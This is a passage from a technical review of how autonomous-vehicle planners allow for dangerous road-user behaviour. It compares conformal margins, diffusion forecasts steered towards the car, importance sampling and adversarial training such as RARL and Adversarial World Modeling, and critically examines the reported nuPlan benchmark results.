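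Eom and Ersal took the calibration and test examples from the same simulation, with the same error in both. The comparison shows that the method can correct an error present in the calibration data. It doesn't show how the planner would perform with an obstacle that moves in a new way, and the results don't include the length or duration of the detours.

### When behaviour changes after calibration

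A planner can allow for changed behaviour by combining a conformal margin with an ambiguity set. Suppose a share ρ of encounters may change completely, while the forecast errors in the others may grow by up to ε. To cover 95% of encounters after the change, the planner must take the margin that covers 95% + ρ of the old errors and add ε to it. If ρ is 2%, this is the 97% margin plus ε. If ρ reaches 5%, no finite margin is guaranteed to be enough.

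Large allowances therefore lead back to worst-case planning. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, keep the allowance small by assuming that behaviour changes with something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from various conditions. On the road, the model produces artificial calibration data for the current conditions, so the ambiguity set only has to cover the difference between these data and reality. In simulated crowds, their planner met its safety target under several changes of conditions, while a planner whose margins were set for the training conditions broke the safety limits more often. The method helps if cyclists veer more in dense traffic, but not if they start to veer for a reason the car can't observe.

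The car's own plan can also change how people behave. A cyclist may ride further out when cars give him more room, so forecast errors recorded while cars passed close by don't reflect how he rides once they move aside. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) handles this by recalibrating repeatedly as the planner changes, and gives conditions under which the process converges.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety at every stage of this process. They begin with a margin known to be safe, for example 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path, and record how far pedestrians really stray. Before each change of plan, they add an allowance for how people might react:

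new margin ≥ margin measured under the old plan + β · (largest change in the car's controls)

The constant β limits how strongly people can react to a small change in the car's driving. If this limit holds and there are enough recordings at each stage, the planner keeps the chosen safety level with high confidence. The limit is a strong assumption for pedestrians, because a tiny difference in the car's speed may determine whether someone crosses or waits. A β large enough to allow for that would make the margin very wide.

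Other methods adjust the margin continually while the car drives. Their guarantee concerns the long-run average error rate, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out about a recent example. A car could meet this guarantee by being too cautious in ordinary encounters, yet still leave too little room when a cyclist veers.

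## Can dangerous behaviour be generated during planning?

While the car drives, Zhao and Soatto's system generates dangerous behaviour directed at each plan it is considering, then weighs this against ordinary behaviour. This targets the pessimism more precisely than a conformal margin, which widens the space around a predicted path equally in all directions, whatever the car intends to do. Zhao and Soatto preferred generating dangerous behaviour during planning to training on a prepared collection of dangerous scenes, because a planner trained that way may fail when someone misbehaves in a way the collection doesn't include.

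### From random noise to a predicted path

The forecaster is a *diffusion model*, the kind used in many image generators. *MotionDiffuser* (Jiang, Cornman and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which forecasts the paths of several road users together.

The training program adds random noise to every position in a recorded path and trains a neural network D to recover the original path by minimising the squared error. It varies the size of the noise, σ, so that the network learns to clean up both slightly noisy paths and almost pure noise. Zhao and Soatto trained their network on about 160,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving that comes with a simulator.

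To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. If y is the current noisy path, each step moves it in the direction

(D(y) − y) / σ²

This direction, called the *score*, points towards paths that are more probable given the scene. Each random start leads to its own finished path, so repeated runs produce a range of futures. A pedestrian might wait at the kerb in one run and walk across in another.

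Such a model can represent a cyclist who usually rides straight but occasionally swerves, which a forecaster limited to a single bell curve can't. But it learns from ordinary recordings how often cyclists swerve, so Zhao and Soatto expect it to underestimate rare dangerous behaviour.

### Steering the forecast towards the car

Because the model builds a path step by step, a designer can influence the result without retraining it. This is called *guidance*. Jiang and colleagues used it to make forecasts satisfy extra constraints, by adding the gradient of a cost function to each step. Zhao and Soatto use it to pull another road user towards the car's plan:

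steered direction = (D(y) − y) / σ² − λ · gradient of L

L is the average distance, over the planning period, between the car's planned positions and the predicted positions of whichever road user comes closest to them. The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but the pull it describes requires a minus.)

The two terms compete. The first moves the path towards behaviour that the model considers normal, and the second moves it towards the car. A simplified case shows how they balance. Suppose the forecast of a cyclist's sideways position is a bell curve centred on his lane, with standard deviation s, and the car is on his left. A constant pull to the left multiplies the probability of position y by e^(λy), which gives

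e^(−y²/2s²) · e^(λy) = constant · e^(−(y − λs²)²/2s²)

The result is the same bell curve, shifted to the left by λ · s². With a pull of λ = 1 per metre, the shift is 9 centimetres if s is 0.3 metres and 2.25 metres if s is 1.5 metres. Steering therefore changes uncertain forecasts much more than confident ones.

This keeps the dangerous forecasts plausible, but it also carries over the forecaster's faults. If training on the recordings has led the forecaster to assign far too little probability to cyclists leaving their line, a moderate pull won't produce a full veer. Zhao and Soatto say that their method can predict dangerous behaviour absent from the training data. In this simplified case, it can do so only if the ordinary forecast is already broad enough.

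### Scoring a plan against both kinds of forecast

The planner evaluates each candidate plan r under a mixture of the ordinary forecast P and the forecast A_r, which the system has steered towards that plan:

mixture for plan r = (1 − w) · P + w · A_r

The expected cost is then (1 − w) times the average cost under ordinary behaviour plus w times the average cost under steered behaviour. Zhao and Soatto draw ten futures for each plan, two ordinary and eight steered, so w is 0.8.

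They built this into PDM-Closed, an existing rule-based planner. PDM-Closed proposes a fixed number of plans that follow the lane at various speeds and sideways offsets, simulates them, and scores each for collisions, progress, comfort and other factors. It normally assumes all other agents keep a constant velocity. Each candidate plan now needs its own steered forecasts, so the computation grows with the number of candidates.

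The mixture keeps at least 1 − w of every ordinary future's original probability, which is a fifth when w is 0.8. This also limits how far the mixture can be from the ordinary forecast P. The KL divergence KL(P ‖ mixture) is at most ln(1/(1 − w)), which is 1.6 nats here. By contrast, a planner that minimises CVaR can give zero weight to the futures in which things go well.

That is still a loose limit. In the cyclist example, suppose he veers with probability p in the ordinary forecast and b in the steered one, whichever way the car passes. The planner then uses a veer probability of

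(1 − w) · p + w · b

If p is close to zero and w is 0.8, the car moves aside when b is between about 1.5% and 59%, and stays behind the cyclist when b is higher. If steering produced a veer every time, the planner would act as if 80% of cyclists veered and would never pass. A weight of 0.8 therefore gives reasonable driving in this example only if many steered cyclists do not veer.

The weight is also the same in every scene. It doesn't fall when a pedestrian is standing with her back to the road, so only the forecaster's predictions of what she might do can make the planner less cautious about her.

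### Who moves first?

Kedia and colleagues define a game in which the forecaster commits to a distribution and the planner responds. Zhao and Soatto reverse the order, so the planner proposes a plan first and the forecaster then chooses a forecast against that plan. This can make the same situation look more dangerous.

Suppose a robot can pass a person on the left or the right, or stop. The person can block only one side.

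| Robot's choice | Cost if she blocks the left | Cost if she blocks the right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 100 | 0 |
| Pass on the right | 0 | 100 |
| Stop | 60 | 60 |

An adversary that must commit before seeing the plan does best by blocking each side half the time, because if it favoured one side, the robot would pass on the other side at a lower expected cost. When each side is blocked half the time, passing on either side has an expected cost of 50, so the robot goes.

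An adversary that sees the plan blocks whichever side the robot has picked. Passing now costs 100 and stopping costs 60, so the robot stops. In symbols,

max over forecasts, min over plans = 50

min over plans, max over forecasts = 60

Moving second never hurts the adversary, so in any such game the robot's cost is at least as high when the adversary moves second as when it moves first. The difference disappears if the robot picks a side at random and the adversary knows only the odds. The cost of passing is then 50 again, because the adversary can't tell which side to block. But a planner that scores each plan separately, against forecasts aimed at that plan, gets no benefit from choosing at random.

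Real pedestrians rarely know a robot's plan, but reachability analysis also assumes an adversary that knows the controller's action. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls this an "instantaneous informational advantage" and explains that the actual disturbance need not react to the controller. A guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, including whichever one happens to be worst for the chosen action. This reasoning is sound for a guarantee, but it exaggerates the average cost of passing someone who isn't trying to get in the way.

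The mixture weight limits the exaggeration. If the ordinary forecast leaves both sides clear and the steered forecast always blocks the robot's side, passing costs

(1 − w) · 0 + w · 100 = 100w

The robot goes if the weight w is below 0.6 and stops if it is above. When w is 0.8, the robot goes only if fewer than 75% of the steered forecasts block its way. If the adversary had to commit first, the penalty for passing would be only 50w, and the robot would go at any weight.

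### Jaywalkers and red lights in simulation

Zhao and Soatto tested the planner in nuPlan's simulator with three kinds of dangerous scene. In the first, a lone jaywalker starts at rest beside the road and then either runs or walks slowly across. The second adds several normally driven vehicles. In the third, a vehicle runs a red light. The road users' accelerations, the place where the jaywalker crossed and the time when the vehicle ran the light varied between tests.

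These were closed-loop tests. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or makes too little progress. Otherwise it is a weighted average, up to 100, of measures such as time to collision, progress and comfort.

All the comparison planners were built on the same basic planner. The constant-velocity version was the original PDM-Closed, and the others used ordinary forecasts from the diffusion model. Two of them minimised expected cost but rejected plans whose estimated collision probability exceeded a limit.

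| Planner | One pedestrian | Pedestrian and traffic | Red light | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 68.1 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| Expected cost | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CVaR | 84.1 | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 70.5 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| No collision risk allowed | 83.6 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Collision risk up to 10% | 85.6 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Mixture | 87.1 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

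The mixture had the highest overall score, 3.1 points ahead of CVaR, and did well in all three kinds of scene. CVaR matched it at red lights but did slightly worse than minimising expected cost when there was other traffic around the pedestrian. The limits on collision risk made almost no difference at red lights. Zhao and Soatto suspect that the plans these limits ruled out had such high expected costs that the planner would have rejected them anyway.

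The lead over CVaR is hard to interpret. Zhao and Soatto tested CVaR only at risk level 0.5, where it can at most double the probability of any future. They didn't test CVaR with steered forecasts, so the lead may come more from the steered forecasts than from the mixture. They also reported no error margins for the scores.

One strength of the test is that the planner had to cope with jaywalkers that its own steered forecaster hadn't generated. However, the jaywalkers weren't adapting to the car in order to hit it. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes a harsher kind of test, also in nuPlan, in which guided sampling controls one chosen road user and regenerates its movement at every time step, so it adapts as the car reacts. That steering is used to test a planner and isn't part of the planner's own forecasts.

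### Why can slowing down cause a collision?

The scenes with a single pedestrian show most clearly what separates the planners.

| Planner | Fast jaywalker | Slow jaywalker |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 53.3 | 82.8 |
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100 |
| CVaR | 68.3 | 100 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| No collision risk allowed | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| Collision risk up to 10% | 71.3 | 100 |
| Mixture | 74.2 | 100 |

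Worst-case planning did far better than any other method when the pedestrian ran, but far worse when he walked. It slowed the car, which let a runner cross safely but brought the car to a walker's crossing point just as he arrived.

For example, suppose a car 5 metres long is travelling at 15 metres per second, 45 metres from the point where a slow walker will cross. If it keeps its speed, its rear bumper clears that point after 3.3 seconds. The walker steps into the lane after 3.4 seconds, behind the car.

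Now suppose the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, for the first two seconds in case he starts to run. When he steps out, the car is still 3.6 metres short of him and moving at 11 metres per second. Even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 7.6 metres to stop, so it hits him. (Hard braking from the start would have stopped it in time, but a planner that only slows a little has the worst of both.)

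The action that looks most cautious isn't always the safest. In the cyclist example, staying behind has a cost of 10 whatever the cyclist does, but merely slowing down here offers no such guarantee. A planner that considers only a running pedestrian will slow down, which endangers a walking one.

Which planner is better depends on how common each kind of jaywalker is. If a fraction f of them run, worst-case planning has the higher average score when

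91.9f + 49.0(1 − f) > 74.2f + 100(1 − f)

This simplifies to 17.7f > 51(1 − f), or f > 51/68.7. Worst-case planning would therefore be better only if more than about 74% of jaywalkers ran.

In the tests with other traffic, worst-case planning scored 78.2 with fast jaywalkers and the mixture scored 76.8. If the overall score for these scenes is the plain average of the fast and slow cases, as it is with a single pedestrian, worst-case planning scored about 84 with slow jaywalkers and the mixture about 94. On that assumption, worst-case planning did far better with slow jaywalkers here than with a lone one (49.0), but it would outscore the mixture only if more than about 88% of jaywalkers were fast.

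These percentages compare simulator scores, and the simulator gives zero both for hitting a pedestrian and for making too little progress. A designer who considers a collision much worse than too little progress would arrive at a different threshold.

### How much weight should the danger get?

Zhao and Soatto also varied the mixture weight in the scenes with one pedestrian.

| Weight w on steered forecasts | Score |
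|---|---|
| 0 | 79.6 |
| 0.2 | 80.5 |
| 0.4 | 83.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 |
| 0.8 | 87.1 |
| 1.0 | 62.1 |

The score rises slowly as the weight increases, then drops by 25 points when no ordinary forecasts remain. Keeping two ordinary forecasts out of ten was enough to prevent the drop.

One possible reason is that the planner's cost has an upper limit. If the steered pedestrian hits the car under every candidate plan, the steered forecasts add nearly the same cost to each plan. The planner's choice then depends on the ordinary forecasts, even if their weight is only 0.2. When the steered forecasts have a weight of 1.0, the plans' costs differ only because of small differences in how the simulated collisions happen.

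The strength of the pull, λ, mattered much less, with a score of 87.1 at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Zhao and Soatto give two explanations. The cost has an upper limit, so a collision that is already certain can't raise it further, and the diffusion model keeps the steered behaviour realistic.

A designer can't safely take 0.8 from this table as a setting for ordinary roads, because every scene contains someone breaking the rules. The standard nuPlan benchmark, Val14, consists of more ordinary driving, but Zhao and Soatto give no score for the mixture on it. They call the benchmark saturated because all their comparison planners scored between 91 and 92.

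That score would matter because a small loss in ordinary scenes could outweigh the gain in dangerous ones. The mixture scored 7.1 points higher than expected cost in the dangerous scenes. If one scene in a thousand is dangerous, this adds about 0.007 points to the average over all scenes. An average loss of 0.01 points in the other 999 would more than cancel it, at least on a scale that counts a collision as no worse than getting stuck.

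### Sampling danger without exaggerating it

A planner can also generate dangerous futures more often without treating them as more probable. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) does this with *importance sampling*. It draws some futures more often than they are forecast to occur, then corrects for this by giving each future a weight equal to its forecast probability divided by the probability of drawing it.

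Suppose the forecast gives the veer a probability of 0.1% and the planner draws it half the time. Each veer then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each future without a veer gets 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. For keeping course, the average cost is

0.5 · 0.002 · 100 + 0.5 · 1.998 · 0 = 0.1

This is the correct expected cost under the forecast. Sixteen ordinary draws would nearly always miss the veer, but if each draw has a 50% chance of being a veer, the chance that all sixteen miss it is 1 in 65,536.

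A neural network in *LEADER* sets which behaviours are sampled more often. It learns by playing a game against the planner. The network searches for the routes of other road users that most reduce the planner's estimated value, while the planner searches for the best response. Danesh and colleagues tested LEADER in simulated traffic based on a square in Addis Ababa, a roundabout in Swindon and a highway in Singapore. They report that it drove more safely, efficiently and smoothly than other risk-aware methods.

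Importance sampling solves the problem of too few draws but can't fix a wrong forecast. If cyclists really veer in 2% of encounters and the forecast gives 0.1%, the correction restores the 0.1% and the car keeps its course. Zhao and Soatto make this objection, which is why their mixture doesn't correct the weights. The drawback is that w no longer corresponds to any real frequency, so the designer must set it by experiment or judgement.

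Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, take a simpler approach. They generate a varied set of plausible futures with a diffusion model and optimise the car's path against that set. They report better safety, efficiency and comfort than earlier planners on two large driving datasets. This avoids reducing the forecast to a single future, but the planner can prepare for a dangerous future only if the set includes it.

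### Generating the car's own mistakes

A planner can generate dangerous errors in the car's own sensors as well as bad driving by others. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) generates such errors for a simulated car that crosses a four-way junction while another vehicle approaches. The car measures that vehicle's position and speed with random errors, and occasionally a run of unlucky errors leads to a collision.

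Wang and colleagues trained diffusion models to produce such runs of errors. While the car is still some distance from the junction, the planner repeats these steps:

1. It generates 200 sequences of sensor errors that might end in a collision.
2. It simulates where both vehicles would go under each sequence, and keeps the 40 cases in which they come closest.
3. It chooses the path that maximises the smallest distance to the other vehicle at any moment in any of the 40 cases.

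This is worst-case planning over a generated set, with no ordinary futures to balance it. Closer to the junction, the models can no longer produce new cases. The planner then reuses the last batch, drops the cases that don't match the current sensor data, and applies the most cautious acceleration that any remaining case requires.

The original models' slowness was a serious obstacle. They removed noise in 1,000 steps and took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 sequences. Wang and colleagues trained faster models to imitate them in a single step, which cut the time to 0.28 seconds. The faster models lost some variety. For vehicles approaching from the north, a measure of how much of the full range of collisions the model reproduces fell from 0.90 to 0.20.

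Most of the generated sequences don't cause a collision. The faster models produced collisions in 27% of cases for vehicles from the south, but in only 1.4% to 2.3% for the other three directions. At the lower rates, a batch of 200 sequences contains about three to five collisions, so most of the 40 cases that the planner guards against are near misses.

In 130,000 simulations each, the planner had 11 collisions (0.846 per 10,000 runs) and the comparison controller, a standard formula that sets acceleration from speed and the gap ahead, had 29 (2.231 per 10,000). The difference is statistically significant, but the generated failures may not explain all of it, because the two systems also choose actions differently and the experiment did not include a version of the planner that used ordinary sensor errors.

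The extra safety did not appear to slow the planner down. It failed to reach its destination within the time limit in 85.6% of runs, against 86.7% for the comparison controller. But both systems missed the limit so often that these rates are a poor guide to how long a typical crossing took. The other vehicle also followed the driving model the planner assumed when generating the failures, so the simulations didn't test what happens when that driver departs from the model.

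## Can adversarial training spare normal driving?

A planner that generates other agents' dangerous behaviour during planning has to do so again for every decision while the car is moving. Adversarial training instead trains the planner beforehand against an opponent that generates this behaviour, so the planner needs no extra computation on the road. However, the caution it learns in training may carry over to ordinary traffic, where nobody is attacking it.

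### Training against a learned opponent

The standard method comes from robotics. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, hop and swim while a second neural network pushed them about. Their method, known as RARL, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The game is zero-sum, so whatever reward the robot's controller gains, the adversary loses. The two train in turn:

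1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the controller for several rounds.
2. Hold the controller fixed and train the adversary for several rounds.
3. Repeat.

The pushes represent the simulator's errors, such as a wrong value for the robot's weight or the friction of the floor, and the adversary learns where they do the most harm. In one task, a moving cart has to balance a pole. When the pole is upright and the cart is moving fast, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

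The designer controls how pessimistic the training is by limiting the adversary's force, much like choosing the risk level in CVaR. Setting the limit to zero gives ordinary training, but if the limit is too high, the robot can never succeed and so learns nothing.

In these experiments, adversarial training (RARL) did little or no harm to performance when the adversary was absent. The best controller trained with RARL scored 5,444 with a running robot, compared with 5,093 after ordinary training, and 5,854 with a walking robot, compared with 5,418. The two methods tied at balancing a pole, and RARL scored about 1% lower on swimming and hopping.

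### Unstable training and timid controllers

A later comparison in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) conflicts with this favourable picture. Under adversarial disturbances, RARL either went unstable or had much larger losses than the paper's own controllers, which are provably stable.

One reason is that the two networks can keep cycling, as a forecaster and a planner can, and small gradient steps don't always prevent it. Consider a game in which the planner picks a number x to make the product x · y small, while the adversary picks y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

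new x = x − η · y, and new y = y + η · x

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²) · (x² + y²)

When both players update at the same time, every step takes them further from the equilibrium. If they take turns, they stop spiralling outwards but circle the equilibrium without reaching it. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), finding the equilibrium can be prohibitively difficult with neural networks, and RARL trains one player at a time for this reason.

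During adversarial training, the controller can learn to handle the latest adversary and neglect everything else. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a remedy in which the adversary sometimes plays the average of its past strategies. This is meant to help the controller cope with other disturbances and still perform well when there are none.

A simpler cause of timid behaviour is that a zero-sum adversary has no reason to hold back. Suppose a push of size w does damage P · w², and the designer subtracts a penalty of γ² · w² from the adversary's reward. If γ² is smaller than P, a bigger push always increases that reward. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) gives the general form of the condition that γ² must exceed P, and notes that the disturbances may be arbitrarily large when it is not met.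 *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when the designer caps the force instead, the adversary almost always does best at the cap.

A controller that faces only the strongest disturbances in training gets no practice at normal operation. The 2019 paper therefore partly rewards the adversary for cooperating, so that the adversary starts with weak disturbances and moves to stronger ones as the controller improves.

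RARL trains a separate network as an adversary that applies forces. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) instead used the learned model of the environment as the adversary, training it to be pessimistic. Nie and colleagues do something similar with a model of traffic.

### Turning a traffic model into an adversary

Nie and colleagues' method, *Adversarial World Modeling* (AWM), starts from Plan-R1, an existing driving system in which one neural network plans the car's path and another forecasts everyone else's. Both networks build a path step by step from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements, as a language model builds a sentence from words. Each step depends on what everyone has just done, so the forecast traffic reacts to the car. The forecaster was trained on 900,000 recorded nuPlan scenes and the planner on 90,000.

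To create the adversary, Nie and colleagues give each of the other road users a role, either *background* or *attacker*. Each role is a learned vector that the network adds to its description of the road user, once before it works out how road users affect each other and again before it picks the next movement. The background vector starts at zero, so traffic without attackers initially behaves as it does in the original forecaster. During training, a KL penalty keeps the background traffic close to that forecaster. Attackers choose from the same vocabulary of movements as everyone else.

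At most two road users attack in any scene. Even with this limit, a scene with 20 other road users has 20 possible single attackers and 190 possible pairs. AWM avoids trying them all:

1. It simulates the scene with everyone in the background role. It scores each road user for threats such as closeness, blocking and cutting in, and deducts points for physically implausible or off-road movement.
2. It makes a shortlist of up to five, favouring road users who threaten the car at moments when the others on the list don't.
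3. A learned selector picks the main attacker.
4. It simulates the scene again with that attacker active, and a second network picks the most useful partner.
5. A third network estimates the probability that the partner would make things worse for the car. The partner joins only if this probability is above a threshold.

A partner joined in 34% of scenes. Forcing a pair into every scene lowered the planner's average reward over the worst fifth of scenes only slightly, from 0.776 to 0.756, but made the traffic less realistic, raising the displacement error from 1.55 to 2.35.

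### Giving each attacker the right credit

When two attackers get the car into trouble, the training program has to work out how much each contributed. Suppose one vehicle blocks the lane on the left while another brakes ahead. The planner scores 0.9 against either alone but 0.4 against both. Rewarding each attacker only for the damage it could do alone would give both nothing. Rewarding every candidate attacker equally for the total damage would also reward road users that weren't involved.

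AWM replays the scene with one attacker switched back to the background role. If A is the set of attackers and U is the planner's utility, attacker i receives

a · [U(A without i) − U(A)] + b · [U(no attackers) − U(A)]

where a and b are weights. In the example, both differences are 0.5 for each attacker. The vehicle stays in the scene during the replay and only its role changes, so the comparison isn't distorted by a gap in the traffic.

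Without attackers, the planner's average reward over its worst fifth of scenes was 0.926. AWM's attackers reduced it to 0.776. Attackers trained with one shared reward reduced it only to 0.897, and their traffic was far less realistic, with a displacement error of 11.8.

Nie and colleagues adapted KING, an earlier method that searches directly for damaging movements. Its attacks reduced performance on the same measure by nearly twice as much, but the displacement error rose to 5.06 and collisions among the background traffic became about three times as common.

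AWM's attacks are also often implausible. When Nie and colleagues used the adversary to control traffic in nuPlan's simulator, they added a check for jumps in movement, invalid positions on the map and similar faults. It rejected about half of the adversary's proposed updates, compared with about 6% for ordinary traffic. They describe the check as part of the simulator tests, so the planner may have trained against attacks the check would have rejected.

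### Regret against an earlier planner

With the adversary trained and frozen, the planner drives each scene in ordinary traffic, against one attacker and against two. Its regret under an attack is

regret = U(earlier planner) − U(current planner)

where the earlier planner, a frozen copy from before the adversarial training, takes the place of Kedia and colleagues' human demonstrator.

Because the earlier planner never changes, subtracting its utility doesn't alter how training adjusts the current planner to any one attack. It only affects which attack training emphasizes more. An invented example shows the difference.

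| Attack | Earlier planner's utility | Current planner's utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Two attackers | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The two-attacker case looks more urgent when judged by utility alone, although it may be almost impossible to escape. Ranking by regret instead prioritises the single-attacker case, which the planner now handles worse than before.

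The drawback of measuring regret against an earlier planner is that regret is zero when both planners handle an attack equally badly, even if a good driver would escape easily. A demonstrator would show that a better response exists.

Training then minimises the CVaR of regret over the worst 25% of attacks. With only two kinds of attack, the one with the higher regret gets a weight of four times its probability, capped at 1, and the other gets the rest. If the two-attacker case has the higher regret and a probability of 10%, its weight is 0.4.

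These probabilities come from the network that decides whether a second attacker would be useful. They don't estimate how often two drivers together endanger a car on real roads. CVaR therefore sets priorities for training here and doesn't measure the planner's real risk.

### Penalties for driving worse in normal traffic

Three terms in the training loss apply only to ordinary traffic. The first rewards good driving as usual. The second penalises the KL divergence between the movements the new planner chooses and those the earlier planner would choose. The third applies if the new planner's utility falls short of the earlier planner's by more than a tolerance ε:

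penalty = (shortfall − ε)²

With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, the penalty is 0.0001 for a shortfall of 0.02 and 0.0016 for one of 0.05. The penalty therefore stays close to zero for small shortfalls and grows quickly for larger ones.

The KL term creates a *trust region*, a limit on how far training can move the planner from its starting point. This helps preserve ordinary driving. It also keeps the frozen adversary useful, because attacks that worked against the earlier planner are likely to remain dangerous for one that drives similarly.

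Nie and colleagues prove a bound on this. If the KL divergence is at most κ in every possible situation, then over H steps the total utility of the two planners under the same traffic differs by at most

H · (H + 1) · u_max · √(κ/2)

where u_max is the largest possible utility, positive or negative, of a single step. The bound is loose. Two planners can never differ by more than 2H · u_max anyway, so for a plan of 16 steps it is informative only if κ is below about 0.028 nats. The actual training penalises the average divergence along a simulated drive and sets no limit for every situation. As Nie and colleagues acknowledge, the theory explains why the penalty should help but doesn't guarantee that it will.

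Another part of the loss discourages the planner from breaking rules to escape an attacker, for example by driving off the road. It sets target limits of 5% for collisions with other road users, 3% for collisions with fixed objects and 2% for leaving the road. During training, it shifts weight towards whichever limit the planner exceeds most.

### Better in difficult scenes, no worse in ordinary ones

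The main tests were closed-loop, with scores up to 100. Test14-random contains randomly chosen nuPlan scenes, and Test14-hard contains difficult ones. In both, the other traffic either follows its recorded movements or reacts to the car. InterPlan adds hazards such as jaywalkers and accident sites to nuPlan scenes.

| Test | Plan-R1 | After AWM training |
|---|---|---|
| Test14-hard, recorded traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 |
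| Test14-hard, reactive traffic | 77.20 | 78.48 |
| Test14-random, recorded traffic | 91.23 | 91.24 |
| Test14-random, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan | 56.64 | 58.74 |
| InterPlan long-tail | 34.89 | 40.70 |

On these scores, adversarial training can spare normal driving. The planner improved in difficult scenes and did no worse in ordinary ones.

The largest gain, on the long-tail test, should be treated with some caution. Nie and colleagues built this test themselves by modifying ten base scenes in eight ways, always with a jaywalking pedestrian. Three of the eight versions were meant to vary how assertively the surrounding drivers behaved, but Plan-R1 scored exactly 33.30 on all three. These three versions seem to have been nearly the same test for Plan-R1, yet they account for more than half of the total gain. Neither the code nor the list of modified scenes is public.

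A planner can also do well on these tests without adversarial training. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that Zhao and Soatto built on, scored 45.93 on the long-tail scenes, 69.64 on InterPlan and 91.64 on Test14-random with reactive traffic, all higher than the AWM planner's scores. It did much worse on Test14-hard, scoring 65.08 with recorded traffic.

### What happens if both players train together?

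Nie and colleagues compared four ways of training, with three runs each. In the table, the Test14-hard scores are for recorded traffic and the Test14-random scores are for reactive traffic. Computing time is relative to that of the AWM method.

| Training | Test14-hard | Test14-random | Spread between runs (hard) | Completed runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only, no adversary | 77.45 | 90.04 | 0.55 | 3 of 3 | 0.62 |
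| Both players in one continuing loop | 78.30 | 89.30 | 1.65 | 2 of 3 | 2.35 |
| Brief loop, then frozen adversary | 79.30 | 90.20 | 0.85 | 3 of 3 | 1.45 |
| Adversary first, then planner (AWM) | 80.05 | 90.71 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

The continuing loop gave a conflicting result. It raised the difficult-scene score by 0.85 but lowered the ordinary-scene score by 0.74, the trade-off critics of adversarial training would expect. It also took more than twice the computing time of AWM, and one of its three runs failed.

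One failure is weak evidence of how often such training fails. If AWM's runs also had a one-in-three chance of failing, all three would still succeed about 30% of the time. The spread between runs is better evidence that freezing the adversary makes training steadier.

The planner-only row has scores identical to those of the original Plan-R1. If that row is the original planner, the comparison doesn't show how much Plan-R1 would have improved with the same amount of extra training in ordinary traffic.

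With a frozen adversary, the planner responds to an opponent that has already committed to its attacks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) had already recast RARL as a game with a leader and a follower. Because AWM freezes its adversary, its theoretical guarantee weakens with every kind of attack that the adversary fails to cover, and Nie and colleagues note that nobody can observe this gap directly.

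### Measuring the trade-off

Nie and colleagues also varied the strength of the normal-driving penalties, which directly measures the trade-off. The bottom three rows change only the weight on maintaining normal progress, while the top row removes the protection of normal driving altogether.

| Normal-driving penalties | Reward under attack | Test14-hard | Test14-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.9762 | 80.20 | 88.60 |
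| Half the usual progress weight | 0.9760 | 79.75 | 89.85 |
| Usual progress weight | 0.9756 | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Double the usual progress weight | 0.9720 | 78.90 | 90.82 |

Removing the penalties raised the reward under attack by only 0.0006 and the score on difficult scenes (Test14-hard) by 0.15, but it lowered the score on ordinary scenes (Test14-random) by 2.11. At the usual setting, the penalties therefore protected normal driving while barely reducing robustness. Doubling the progress weight raised the score on ordinary scenes by 0.11 but lowered it on difficult ones by 1.15.

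Without the penalties, adversarial training made the car less safe in ordinary scenes as well as more timid. On Test14-random, its collision score, where higher is better, fell from 98.08 to 96.40, and its score for keeping enough time before a possible collision fell from 95.40 to 92.05.

Using CVaR also mattered. When the planner minimised its average regret instead, it scored only 76.80 on Test14-hard, slightly below Plan-R1. However, the paper also reports a score of 77.85 for CVaR over 100% of outcomes, which weights the attacks in the same way and so should be the same objective. Since these two scores differ by 1.05 points, differences of about a point between single scores mean little. The gain of 2.60 on Test14-hard therefore looks real, as does the loss of 2.11 without the penalties, but the gain of 0.67 on Test14-random is best treated as no change.

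### Fewer collisions but less progress

The planner's driving changed in a way that the overall scores don't show. Nie and colleagues ran another test on Test14-hard in which their traffic model controlled the other road users, first with all of them behaving normally and then with up to two attackers. They trained a separate copy of the adversary for this test.

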